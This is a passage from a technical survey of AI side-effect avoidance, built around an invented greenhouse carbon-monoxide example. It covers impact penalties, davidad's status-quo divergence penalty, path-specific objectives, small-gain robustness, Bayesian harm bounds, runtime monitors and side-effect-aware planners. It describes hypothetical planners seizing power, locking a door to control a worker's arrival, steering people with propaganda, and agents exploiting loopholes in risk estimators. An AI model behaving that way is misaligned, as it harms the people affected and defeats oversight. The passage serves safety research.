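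A whitelist works like a frame condition for physical objects. If someone forgets to list a harmless change, the system misses an opportunity but does no damage. However, this protection covers only changes in an object's class. In TurnTrout's example, a magnet wipes a hard drive, but the drive is still classed as a hard drive. Similarly, the greenhouse plan would incur no penalty for poisoning the air, because poisoned air is still classed as air.

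He also found that such a system is "clingy". It is penalised for forbidden changes no matter who causes them, so it has an incentive to stop people from making them, or to put objects in protective storage.

### Larger tests and recent versions

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid doing tasks, and a small disturbance can grow into a large, chaotic one. A program generates the levels at random, so designers cannot tailor a penalty to each. Agents trained only on the tasks did them well but tended to cause large side effects.

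*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the side-effect score is averaged over a series of steps after the agent has finished, because disturbances keep spreading. The earlier grid worlds used random goals defined over everything the agent observes, but in SafeLife these would take far too much training. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) therefore applied attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. SafeLife is much more complex than a room with a vase, but its state is just as closed, because every cell that can change is on the grid and can be included in the score.

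Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of weight. They replace the attainable values with any scoring functions qᵢ, such as a small language model's ratings of how honest or fair an action is. If a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ, and then updates the weight:

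λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the step size. The weight rises after harm and falls after safe actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ̄ is 0.8, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term is 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.009 after 1,000.

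They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, a language model with no penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0 points. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the score was 49.0. Setting a target largely replaces Armstrong and Levinstein's guesswork about μ, provided each harm is small and someone notices it. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

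The proof also assumes that every action except the default has a penalty above zero. If an action releases carbon monoxide but every scoring function gives it the same score as the default, the penalty Δ is zero, so no penalty weight will deter the system from choosing it.

Other recent versions penalise only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) compares actions with inaction at each step and averages only the negative changes in several learned values. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises an action in proportion to the rate at which it does harm compared with a reference action. A robot could then steady a vase without penalty, but someone has to define what counts as worse.

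### Divergence from the status quo

In August 2023, davidad proposed an impact penalty for plans that a verifier would check. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still organises its list of core problems around the ones he set out then. He expected that the easiest plan to find might seize power or take control of variables irrelevant to its task, so he wanted a plan's score to fall as the world's trajectory diverges from the status quo, the trajectory in which no powerful AI system acts. He compared whole trajectories because a score based only on the final state could let the end justify the means. He also wanted plans to earn no extra credit for raising their probability of success above perhaps 98%, so that they would gain nothing by seizing power to do so.

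A divergence penalty gives the system an incentive to control irrelevant variables so that they stay on their expected course. Suppose the model forecasts that a worker will arrive at the greenhouse at 7 o'clock. A plan that locks the door until 7 and then summons the worker makes the forecast come true and so reduces the divergence.

Davidad's remedy was *Knightian uncertainty*, which means considering a range of possibilities without assigning a single probability to each. The model would leave largely open what people decide to do, and the penalty would depend on the largest divergence in the range. He argued that the most effective way to limit the largest divergence is then not to interfere with people.

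One way to write the idea is

score = success − β · max over h in H of D(τ(plan, h), τ(status quo, h))

H is the set of ways people might behave, τ is the resulting trajectory, and D measures the difference between two trajectories. Suppose the worker can choose any arrival time from 5 to 9 o'clock, and D is the difference in arrival times, in hours. If the plan leaves the worker alone, the arrival time is the same in both trajectories whatever the worker chooses, so the maximum is 0. If the plan forces an arrival at 7, the maximum is 2, which occurs when the worker would have come at 5 or 9. Leaving the worker alone therefore scores better, as davidad intended.

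This works only because h is the same in both trajectories. If the penalty compared trajectories with different behaviour, leaving the worker alone could produce a difference of 4 hours, between 5 and 9, while forcing an arrival at 7 would produce at most 2. The system could then lower its penalty by locking the door. Davidad did not specify which comparison he meant, and a commenter asked how he would define divergence.

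The same commenter objected that an AI has to do many things with butterfly effects to achieve anything. The penalty would have to permit all of these and still forbid, for example, propaganda. Using the same h on both sides does not help, because even a fuel delivery shifts the timing of traffic. Comparing probabilities would discount the unpredictable effects, but Lindner and colleagues note that a system that predicts better can foresee more consequences of each action, so it has a stronger incentive to do nothing.

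On propaganda, davidad replied that his provisions would steer the search away from plans that try to influence people. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. When another commenter doubted that the underlying mathematics would be ready, he put the chance of the whole programme working in time at about 30%.

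### Ignoring a variable on purpose

Another commenter suggested *path-specific objectives* as an alternative to penalising divergence. The planner scores each plan as if the irrelevant variables had kept their status quo values, so controlling them or holding them in place does not improve the score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the method for what they call *delicate* variables, such as people's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Let Z(a) be the value that a delicate variable takes after action a, and ā a default action. An ordinary planner chooses a to maximise the expected utility E[U(a, Z(a))]. A path-specific planner maximises

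E[U(a, Z(ā))]

In one example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short route, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short route, because it responds to changes that have already happened.

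Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles. The simulated users become fonder of whatever the system shows them, which makes them easier to predict. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But some drift remained, and drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Proving stability is an open problem. The greenhouse air is not stable in this sense. The planner shuts the vents to save heat and gains nothing from the carbon monoxide, so even if the model included the gas, scoring plans as if the gas had kept its status quo level would not change the planner's choice. A divergence penalty would at least count the gas once someone had added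 it to the model.

### Indirect protection

A penalty calculated from modelled states cannot depend on a variable the model omits. In the greenhouse, the penalty depends only on the predicted temperature, humidity and fuel, so it is the same for a clean burner as for a dirty one. Likewise, if the model of the room omits the vase, the only states are the robot's six squares. All of them remain reachable, so neither measure penalises walking into the vase.

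Random goals worked in Turner and colleagues' experiments, where each goal was a random function of a state that included the crate, the person and the vase. The experiments therefore show that a penalty can protect things the task reward ignores, as long as the model contains them.

A penalty might still protect an omitted variable by chance, if whatever disturbs that variable also disturbs something in the model. The vent calculation can test this. The heater burns 12 kilograms of fuel over a 12-hour night with the vents shut and 60 with them fully open. Suppose the tank holds 100 kilograms, nobody refills it, and the planner can still bring the air to any temperature and humidity. Compared with leaving the heater off, running it makes only the states with more fuel than remains unreachable. Relative reachability is then about 0.12 with the vents shut and 0.60 with them open.

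The penalty thus favours shutting the vents, which is the worst setting for carbon monoxide. Auxiliary goals that need fuel would also favour shutting them. Goals that need dry air would hardly count against shutting them, because the planner can dry the air by opening the vents later, though the workers may already have breathed the gas by then.

A plain penalty on added humidity does better. The burner's water vapour leaves with the air just as its carbon monoxide does, so both build up fourfold when the vents are shut. Suppose the planner minimises fuel plus added humidity, each as a fraction of its highest value:

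| Vent opening | Fuel + humidity | Carbon monoxide (mg per m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 19.3 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 40 |

It would choose the 0.2 setting, which keeps the carbon monoxide at 15. Humidity protects the workers here because it has the same source as the carbon monoxide and leaves by the same route. But nobody could have known to rely on humidity without first thinking about the exhaust, and the protection disappears if the modeller forgot that burning gas releases water.

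Goals learned from real results could capture effects that the world model leaves out. Turner and colleagues imagine training a system to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned about each task as auxiliary goals in a later job. A greenhouse system that had learned to get lettuce picked by noon might have found that picking goes badly after nights with the vents shut, even without a variable for the gas. But it could have learned this only from mornings when the workers were already ill. A verifier also couldn't check the link, because it is missing from the world model.

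*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options attainable utility preservation protects are also the system's own. A heating system can heat just as well after a worker collapses. The paper instead puts a constraint on harm to others first and lets the system pursue its own objective within that constraint. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene. In the greenhouse, that would include the grower's ability to walk in and open the vents, which depends on the air being safe to breathe. But a planner could account for this only if its model represented what the gas does to people.

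## Can a guarantee allow for influences nobody modelled?

Control engineers have long relied on models they know are incomplete. They can prove that a controller keeps a machine stable despite what the model omits, provided the combined effect of the omissions stays below a certain size. Impact penalties count only modelled effects, so this kind of guarantee might cover the unmodelled ones.

### The small-gain theorem

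A heating controller that reads the temperature and adjusts the heater is part of a feedback loop, because each adjustment changes its next reading. Anything that responds to the heater and affects the temperature in turn, such as warm soil, is also part of the loop, even if the model omits it. A disturbance dies away if it shrinks on each trip round the loop, but if it grows, the temperature can swing more and more widely.

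The *gain* of a system is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. For a signal f(t) that lasts from time 0 to T, a common measure of size is √(∫₀ᵀ f(t)² dt). A system with a gain of 0.5 never produces an output more than half the size of its input.

Let M be the known part of the loop and Δ the unknown part. The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames proved in 1966, states that if M and Δ are each stable by themselves, the loop is stable whenever

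gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1

To see why, call this product g and suppose a disturbance d enters the loop. The total signal e is d plus whatever comes back after one trip, and what comes back is at most g times the size of e. So size(e) ≤ size(d) + g × size(e), which gives

size(e) ≤ size(d) / (1 − g)

Suppose M has a gain of 0.5. If the omitted part has a gain of 1.5, then g is 0.75 and a disturbance of size 1 can grow to at most 4. If that gain is 2, then g is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The loop's *stability margin* is therefore 1/0.5, or 2.

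NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) compares two controllers for one machine, whose model is off by up to 10% for slow changes and by more for fast ones. The expected model error is scaled to a gain of 1. The slower controller gives M a gain of 0.3, so it tolerates errors about three times as large as expected. The other is five times as fast and gives M a gain of 1.4, so it fails the test. Both would be stable if the model were exact, but the faster one reacts at frequencies where the model is poor. NASA constructs an unmodelled influence, at 70% of the permitted size, that makes the faster loop oscillate indefinitely.

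For linear systems like these, the test is thus both necessary and sufficient. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) extends this result beyond the standard linear case. The test can still be too strict when engineers know more about Δ than its size. For example, if they know the timing of the unknown response, they can sometimes show that a loop is stable even though it fails the test.

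The theorem doesn't require anyone to name the omitted variables. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the set of systems covered includes models of arbitrarily large order, which means any number of extra variables. Like the frame rule, the theorem covers infinitely many cases in a single statement.

But someone has to supply the bound on Δ. Engineers can estimate it by testing how the machine responds at different frequencies. It helps a little that almost all physical systems respond less and less as their inputs change faster, because models also tend to be least accurate at high frequencies.

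The theorem also covers only influences that feed back into the loop. Carbon monoxide barely affects the greenhouse temperature, so it adds almost nothing to Δ. A heating controller could have an excellent stability margin while the gas builds up, because the theorem guarantees only that signals in the loop stay bounded.

### Stable on paper, unstable in simulation

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own settings as it runs to make a machine behave like a chosen reference model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several of these controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, a number describing how steeply its response falls off for fast inputs. If the designer's description of the machine omits a fast component, this number is wrong.

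Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when such a component is present. In the notation that engineers use for frequency responses, their machine was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's design allowed only for the first factor. The second equals 1 for a constant input and settles about 15 times faster than the first, so it would be easy to overlook. The researchers varied the command (the signal the machine should follow) and the disturbance added to its output:

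| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | settles for a long time, then unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the machine's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. The last two cases fail differently. A small error persists, and the controller keeps adjusting its settings in response, so they drift until the loop becomes unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving it makes the failure take about four times as long.

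Rohrs and colleagues proved that the part of the controller that adjusts the settings has infinite gain. The small-gain theorem therefore can't establish stability, since no limit above zero on the gain of the rest of the loop would bring the product of the two gains below 1. The earlier stability proofs relied on the timing of the machine's response, and the omitted component changed that timing.

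The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted them where engineers could guarantee stability another way, such as by switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In an accompanying commentary, Karl Johan Åström suggested turning adaptation off whenever incoming signals carry too little information to learn from.

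Researchers then developed various modifications to counteract the instabilities, and later obtained guaranteed margins, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems, provided sensors can measure all the modelled states.

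### Proving a plan safe for a whole set of models

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety guarantee to be relative to a set of world models, in which case the plan must meet the specification in every model in the set. The small-gain theorem works this way, with one model for each possible Δ. So do a sound abstraction that allows several next states and davidad's Knightian uncertainty about people's behaviour.

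The price is that a larger set rules out more plans. As Dahleh and colleagues explain, a method that treats every model in the set as possible is too cautious to the extent that some of them are not. The earlier greenhouse figures show how quickly the cost rises. Suppose the model now includes carbon monoxide, with a limit of 30 milligrams per cubic metre on its steady concentration, but the modeller knows only the most that the burner could emit:

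| Highest possible emission (grams per kg of fuel) | Smallest vent opening that passes | Fuel (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5 |
| more than 1.2 | none | – |

If the burner emits 0.3 grams, a modeller who allows for 1.2 makes the grower burn five times as much fuel as necessary, and one who allows for 1.5 can't certify any plan that runs the heater. If the modeller allows for too little, the plan uses little fuel but its guarantee is false.

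The bound here would have to come from testing the burner with the vents shut. Physical limits on a system's power or surroundings might give firmer bounds. For example, a burner with 12 kilograms of fuel left can't burn more than that.

Widening the set of models in other respects, such as heat loss or wind speed, does not account for a gas that none of them include.

### Giving weight to unlikely theories

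A verifier could take account of how well each model in a set fits the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of rival theories of the world, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. Most of the theories may be wrong about whether an action is dangerous, but the highest estimate of the danger among them is at least as high as the correct theory's estimate, so it is a safe upper bound.

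Taken literally, this rule would let one absurd theory veto everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore give each theory a *prior*, its probability before any data, and update this to a *posterior* as observations come in. They rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that if

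α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories they keep.

Suppose there are three theories about running the heater with the vents shut:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The burner burns cleanly | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| It gives off a little carbon monoxide | 0.09 | 2% |
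| It runs short of oxygen and gives off a lot | 0.01 | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.87%, so a verifier that used this average with a limit of 1% would accept the plan. With α at 0.005, the method keeps all three theories, so the bound is 60% and the verifier rejects the plan. This α gives a 95% guarantee only if the true theory had a prior above 0.1.

If the true theory isn't among the hypotheses, its prior is zero and no positive α meets the condition. More data won't fix this. When the observations are independent samples, the posterior settles on whichever theories come closest to predicting them, and those theories may predict temperature very well but still be wrong about poisoning.

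Including more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also lowers the prior probability of each. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00000005, so even a very improbable theory can be enough to rule out a plan.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on an agent that chose one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps, where a reward above a certain threshold set off an explosion. The 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards always included the true one. With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but at high values of α the method usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

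The Bayesian approach does have an advantage over a single model for effects like carbon monoxide. Readings of temperature, humidity and fuel are equally likely under a theory that includes the gas and an otherwise identical one that omits it, so they never change the odds between the two. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the gas, they stay there, and the warning remains as long as α is no more than 0.01. Someone still has to think of the gas and consider it possible, but they don't have to decide whether to include it, as they would with a single model.

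Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete and correct theory among their open problems and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in a risk estimator that only approximates the posterior.

### Checking the model while the plan runs

A system can also watch for signs that its model is wrong. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* method derives a run-time monitor from a model with a safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents the method as a rigorous way to carry the proof over to the real system.

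The monitor compares successive sensor readings and checks whether the model allows the change between them. Suppose the greenhouse model allows the temperature to fall by at most 1°C or rise by at most 2°C in an hour. The check is then

T − 1 ≤ T⁺ ≤ T + 2

where T is the last reading and T⁺ is the new one. After a reading of 18°C, the monitor accepts 17.4°C but raises an alarm at 16.5°C, and a fallback controller takes over. ModelPlex derives such formulas by proof, so no assumption that needs checking gets lost between the model and the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to inaccurate sensors and to actuators that don't do exactly what the controller tells them, as when a wheel slips.

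The monitor has to act before the harm occurs. A program can stop when it detects an error, but a car can't undo a collision. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, an alarm at one foot comes too late, so the monitor must check the stopping distance.

If the controller proposes an action the model doesn't allow, the monitor can replace it before it takes effect, but the monitor can detect a departure of the physical world from the model only from its result. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had stepped in when the departure began, but the alarm comes after that point.

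A greenhouse monitor without a gas sensor could miss a dangerous build-up of carbon monoxide. With the vents shut in the 50-cubic-metre greenhouse from the earlier example, the gas passes 30 milligrams per cubic metre after about seven hours. Meanwhile, the temperature, humidity and fuel could all change just as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer allow for state variables that no sensor can measure, but the monitor then has to infer them from their effects on other variables, and carbon monoxide hardly affects the others.

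If the burner ran short of oxygen, the loss of heat might trigger an alarm. But the designers would have chosen the fallback using the same model, in which the sensible response to a cold greenhouse is to keep the vents shut and burn more fuel. Even turning the burner off might not be enough, because if that happened at 4 a.m. with the vents still shut, more than half the gas would remain when the workers arrived at 7.

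Monitoring replaces some assumptions with measurements, so its guarantee is only as broad as its set of sensors.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Some AI agents come with no written world model to check, but their choices may reveal what they expect to happen. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use those choices to find which parts of the world an agent understands. They also prove that if goals can be arbitrarily long and an agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, no suboptimal agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for every goal. They therefore certify individual transitions, each made up of a state, an action and a possible next state.

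Suppose an action succeeds with probability P. The tester gives the agent n attempts and lets it pursue either of two goals: exactly r successes, or exactly r + 1. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. The second goal is the likelier one when

P > (r + 1)/(n + 1)

The tester repeats the question with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the r at which the agent first prefers the smaller number. With nine attempts and P = 0.37, an agent that knows P switches at r = 3. The tester then estimates P as 0.35, the midpoint of the interval from 0.3 to 0.4.

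Real agents choose imperfectly. Let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible chance. For a certified transition, Lu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With 100 attempts, δ = 0.01 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.008.

In a simulated maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently found a nearly optimal route to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. A planner could use a map of which transitions are certified to stay where its knowledge has passed a test.

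The certificate depends on outside knowledge. To decide whether a transition passes, the tester needs to know its true probability or have a reliable estimate from a simulator, past records or direct tests. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail. They prove that where an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

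The method also assumes a finite list of states that the agent can fully observe. A certificate for a greenhouse planner could cover how shutting the vents affects the temperature. Before it could cover the effect on the air that the workers breathe, someone would have to add carbon monoxide levels to the list of states and install a sensor to measure them.

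## Can today's AI planners and agents recognise unrequested changes?

Most planning programs search for a plan that reaches a goal and ignore whatever else the plan changes. A few research planners count the other changes or ask people about them. Language models now write plans too, and recent benchmarks test whether the models avoid harmful changes nobody requested.

### Counting side effects

In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined a side effect as any change that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly call for. They worked with STRIPS, where a fact stays as it was unless an action adds or deletes it. Let I be the set of facts true at the start, E the set true at the end, and G the set the goal requires. The side effects are then:

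- every fact in E that is in neither I nor G, because it has become true
- every fact in I that is not in E, because it has become false

The simplest careful planner chooses a plan that makes as few unrequested changes to the starting state as possible. Comparing against the starting state doesn't lead it to prevent natural changes, because classical planning assumes that nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself.

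Suppose the goal in the greenhouse is Warm, and the model also contains VentsOpen, TankHalfFull and AirSafe, all true in the evening. Heating with the vents shut has two side effects, because it makes VentsOpen and AirSafe false. Heating with the vents open uses more fuel and makes only TankHalfFull false, so the planner chooses that plan. If the model lacks AirSafe, each plan has one side effect and the two tie.

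Counting also treats a broken vase and a moved chair alike. To pick out the harmful changes, Klassen and colleagues look at what others can still do afterwards. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. For a list H of such goals and the agents who may have them, a plan's score is

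Σ over (goal, agent) in H of w(goal, agent) × [1 if the plan has made the goal unreachable for that agent, otherwise 0]

With every weight w equal to 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares on its way, and a plan that does so blocks only the wood, so it scores 1. A stricter version counts planned routes instead of goals. The cleaning plan scores 2 on that version, because the raccoon can still reach the fountain but not by its planned route.

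The weights can be probabilities that a particular agent will want a particular goal next. Someone still has to write the list H, and the model has to connect the oil to the animals' movements.

### What a learned model may reveal

People have usually written planning models by hand, together with the goals. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper from the same year by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, argues that this kept the two well matched, because the model mostly contained effects that the goal's author had thought about. Someone who sets a goal for a model learned from data may not know which fluents it has, or may misunderstand one, for example by misjudging how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the system to follow norms they haven't stated, such as not injuring people.

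But a learned model may include far more variables than anyone would write by hand. Suppose a program learns a model of a greenhouse from every sensor in the building, including a carbon monoxide detector that the grower has forgotten. The grower asks only for a warm crop and low fuel use. A planner that minimises changes would still count the rise in carbon monoxide as a change, because the model now includes the gas even though the grower's goals don't constrain it.

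This depends on the learning program keeping fluents that the task does not need, and Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to build programs that keep them. The benefit is still a conjecture, because they wrote the domains for their experiments by hand and included the relevant fluents. They also say that the standard planning competitions cannot expose the danger, because the stated goal in those problems is assumed to cover everything people want.

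### Asking which features may change

A planner can also ask people which changes they would mind. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a model into three groups: those the planner may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The planner treats features in the third group as forbidden until a user gives permission.

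Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The times below are invented, as is the corridor:

| Route | Minutes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | 6 | carpet gets dirty |
| Past box 1 | 8 | box 1 moves, door opens |
| Past box 2 | 9 | box 2 moves, door opens |
| Around both boxes | 12 | door opens |
| Along a corridor | 20 | nothing |

The robot first works out which features could matter, so that it asks fewer questions. If it may change everything, its best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. If the carpet is forbidden, the best route involves box 1 and the door. If box 1 is forbidden too, the best route involves box 2. The best route never involves a third box or another door, whatever the user answers, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

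Suppose the robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 20 minutes when a better question would have led to a 12-minute route, a loss of 8 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed the carpet, a loss of 14 minutes. Asking about a box could also lose 14 minutes, since moving the box is useless while the door is forbidden. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers the case where no route is known to be safe. The robot then tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

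The 2018 method assumes that the robot has the complete model, so the robot can ask only about features in that model. A greenhouse planner could ask whether it may keep the vents shut all night. A grower thinking about the crop might well say yes, and the question would help only if it made the grower think of the exhaust.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes plans and a logical checker tests them for safety. STRIPS treats any fact missing from its list of what is presently true as false, but this checker treats it as unknown and asks the user when the plan's safety depends on it. If a plan breaks a safety rule, the checker returns the reasons, for example that the pot is metal and the microwave is on, and the language model revises the plan. In tests on household tasks, the combined system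 took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions.

A language model drafted the checker's safety rules from published documents and a human expert reviewed each one, producing 92 rules in two days. This is an efficient way to list dangers, but the checker queries an unknown fact only if a rule mentions it. Without a rule about exhaust gas, for example, it would never query whether the heater has a flue.

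### Learning a safe model from records

A planner with no model at all can learn one from records of earlier plans. Stern and Juba proposed a cautious way to do this in 2017, and Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it. Each record, or *trajectory*, alternates between states and actions. If action a turned state s into state s′, three things follow:

1. A fact that was not true in s is not a precondition of a.
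2. A fact that is not true in s′ is not an effect of a.
3. A fact that is true in s′ but was not true in s is an effect of a.

"Fact" here includes negative facts, such as the door not being locked. The algorithm first assumes that every possible fact is a precondition of every action and that no action has any effects. It then goes through the records, deleting preconditions by rule 1 and adding effects by rule 3.

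Suppose the action is running the burner for an hour, and there are two records:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | vents open, cold, door locked | vents open, warm, door locked |
| Night 2 | vents open, cold, door unlocked | vents open, warm, door unlocked |

The algorithm learns that the burner makes the greenhouse warm. It drops the door's state from the preconditions, because the burner ran both with the door locked and with it unlocked, but it keeps "vents open" and "cold".

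Juba and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result. The algorithm can miss an effect only if that effect already held before every recorded use of the action. In that case the algorithm keeps it as a precondition, so the planner uses the action only when the missed effect would change nothing.

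This method infers an action's non-effects partly from evidence. If the door is unlocked after the burner runs, the method infers that running the burner does not lock doors. One observation is enough because the method assumes that an action always has the same effects. It also assumes that facts change only through actions, so it keeps a frame axiom.

In the greenhouse, this caution happens to protect the workers. Carbon monoxide does not appear in the records, but the planner cannot run the burner with the vents shut because nobody has recorded that combination. A single record of the burner running for an hour with the vents shut would remove the precondition. The planner could then run the burner with the vents shut for 12 hours, and the proof would still hold for every fluent in the records.

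The price of caution is that the planner may fail to solve problems that the real actions could solve. To make this unlikely, it needs at least m trajectories, where

m ≥ (2 ln 3 × B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

B is the number of ways the objects in a fluent can match the objects in an action. With enough trajectories, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model fails on at most a fraction ε of problems like those in the trajectories. In a delivery example with three actions (driving a truck, loading it and unloading it), B is 6, so setting δ and ε to 5% requires 324 trajectories. In experiments on 12 domains from planning competitions, two trajectories were enough to learn the true model. More trajectories make the model more useful, but it is equally safe with few.

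The 2021 version needs far fewer records than the 2017 version because it generalises across objects. It can learn what driving does from one truck's trip and apply this to any truck and any two places, whereas the 2017 version needed a record of each truck making each trip.

Both versions assume that the planner observes every fluent and that an action's effects never depend on circumstances. Juba and colleagues consider this reasonable for video games or for warehouses with reliable sensors. A burner violates the second assumption because its effect on the air depends on the vents.

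### Language models and non-effects

Language models need no hand-written frame axioms, but they can still lose track of what stays the same. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on eight planning domains described in ordinary English, with questions about what was true after up to 19 actions. As the sequences grew longer, the models' accuracy stayed about the same on facts that actions change directly but fell on facts that never change, such as which rooms connect. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlook these facts because they don't appear in any action's effects.

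Questions about indirect effects were harder. In one domain, a block is "clear" if nothing is on it and "stable" if it is clear and on the table, so moving one block can make another stable. When the models had to write out their answers, GPT-4o got none of these questions right and o1-preview got 18.4%. The standard errors imply that most of the separate scores are based on three to seven questions each. Both models are also now old.

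Writing out the whole state after each action can improve a model's accuracy. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) had models do this and then answer from the final state. On questions about effects in one domain, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 91.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse; in another domain, its accuracy fell from 58.1% to 44.2%. Wu and Liu connect the models' errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

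*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models without extended reasoning: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. Each model received the complete state of a simulated environment, an action, and the code that carries it out, and had to list every change. A program applied the list to the old state, left everything else alone, and compared the result with the true new state.

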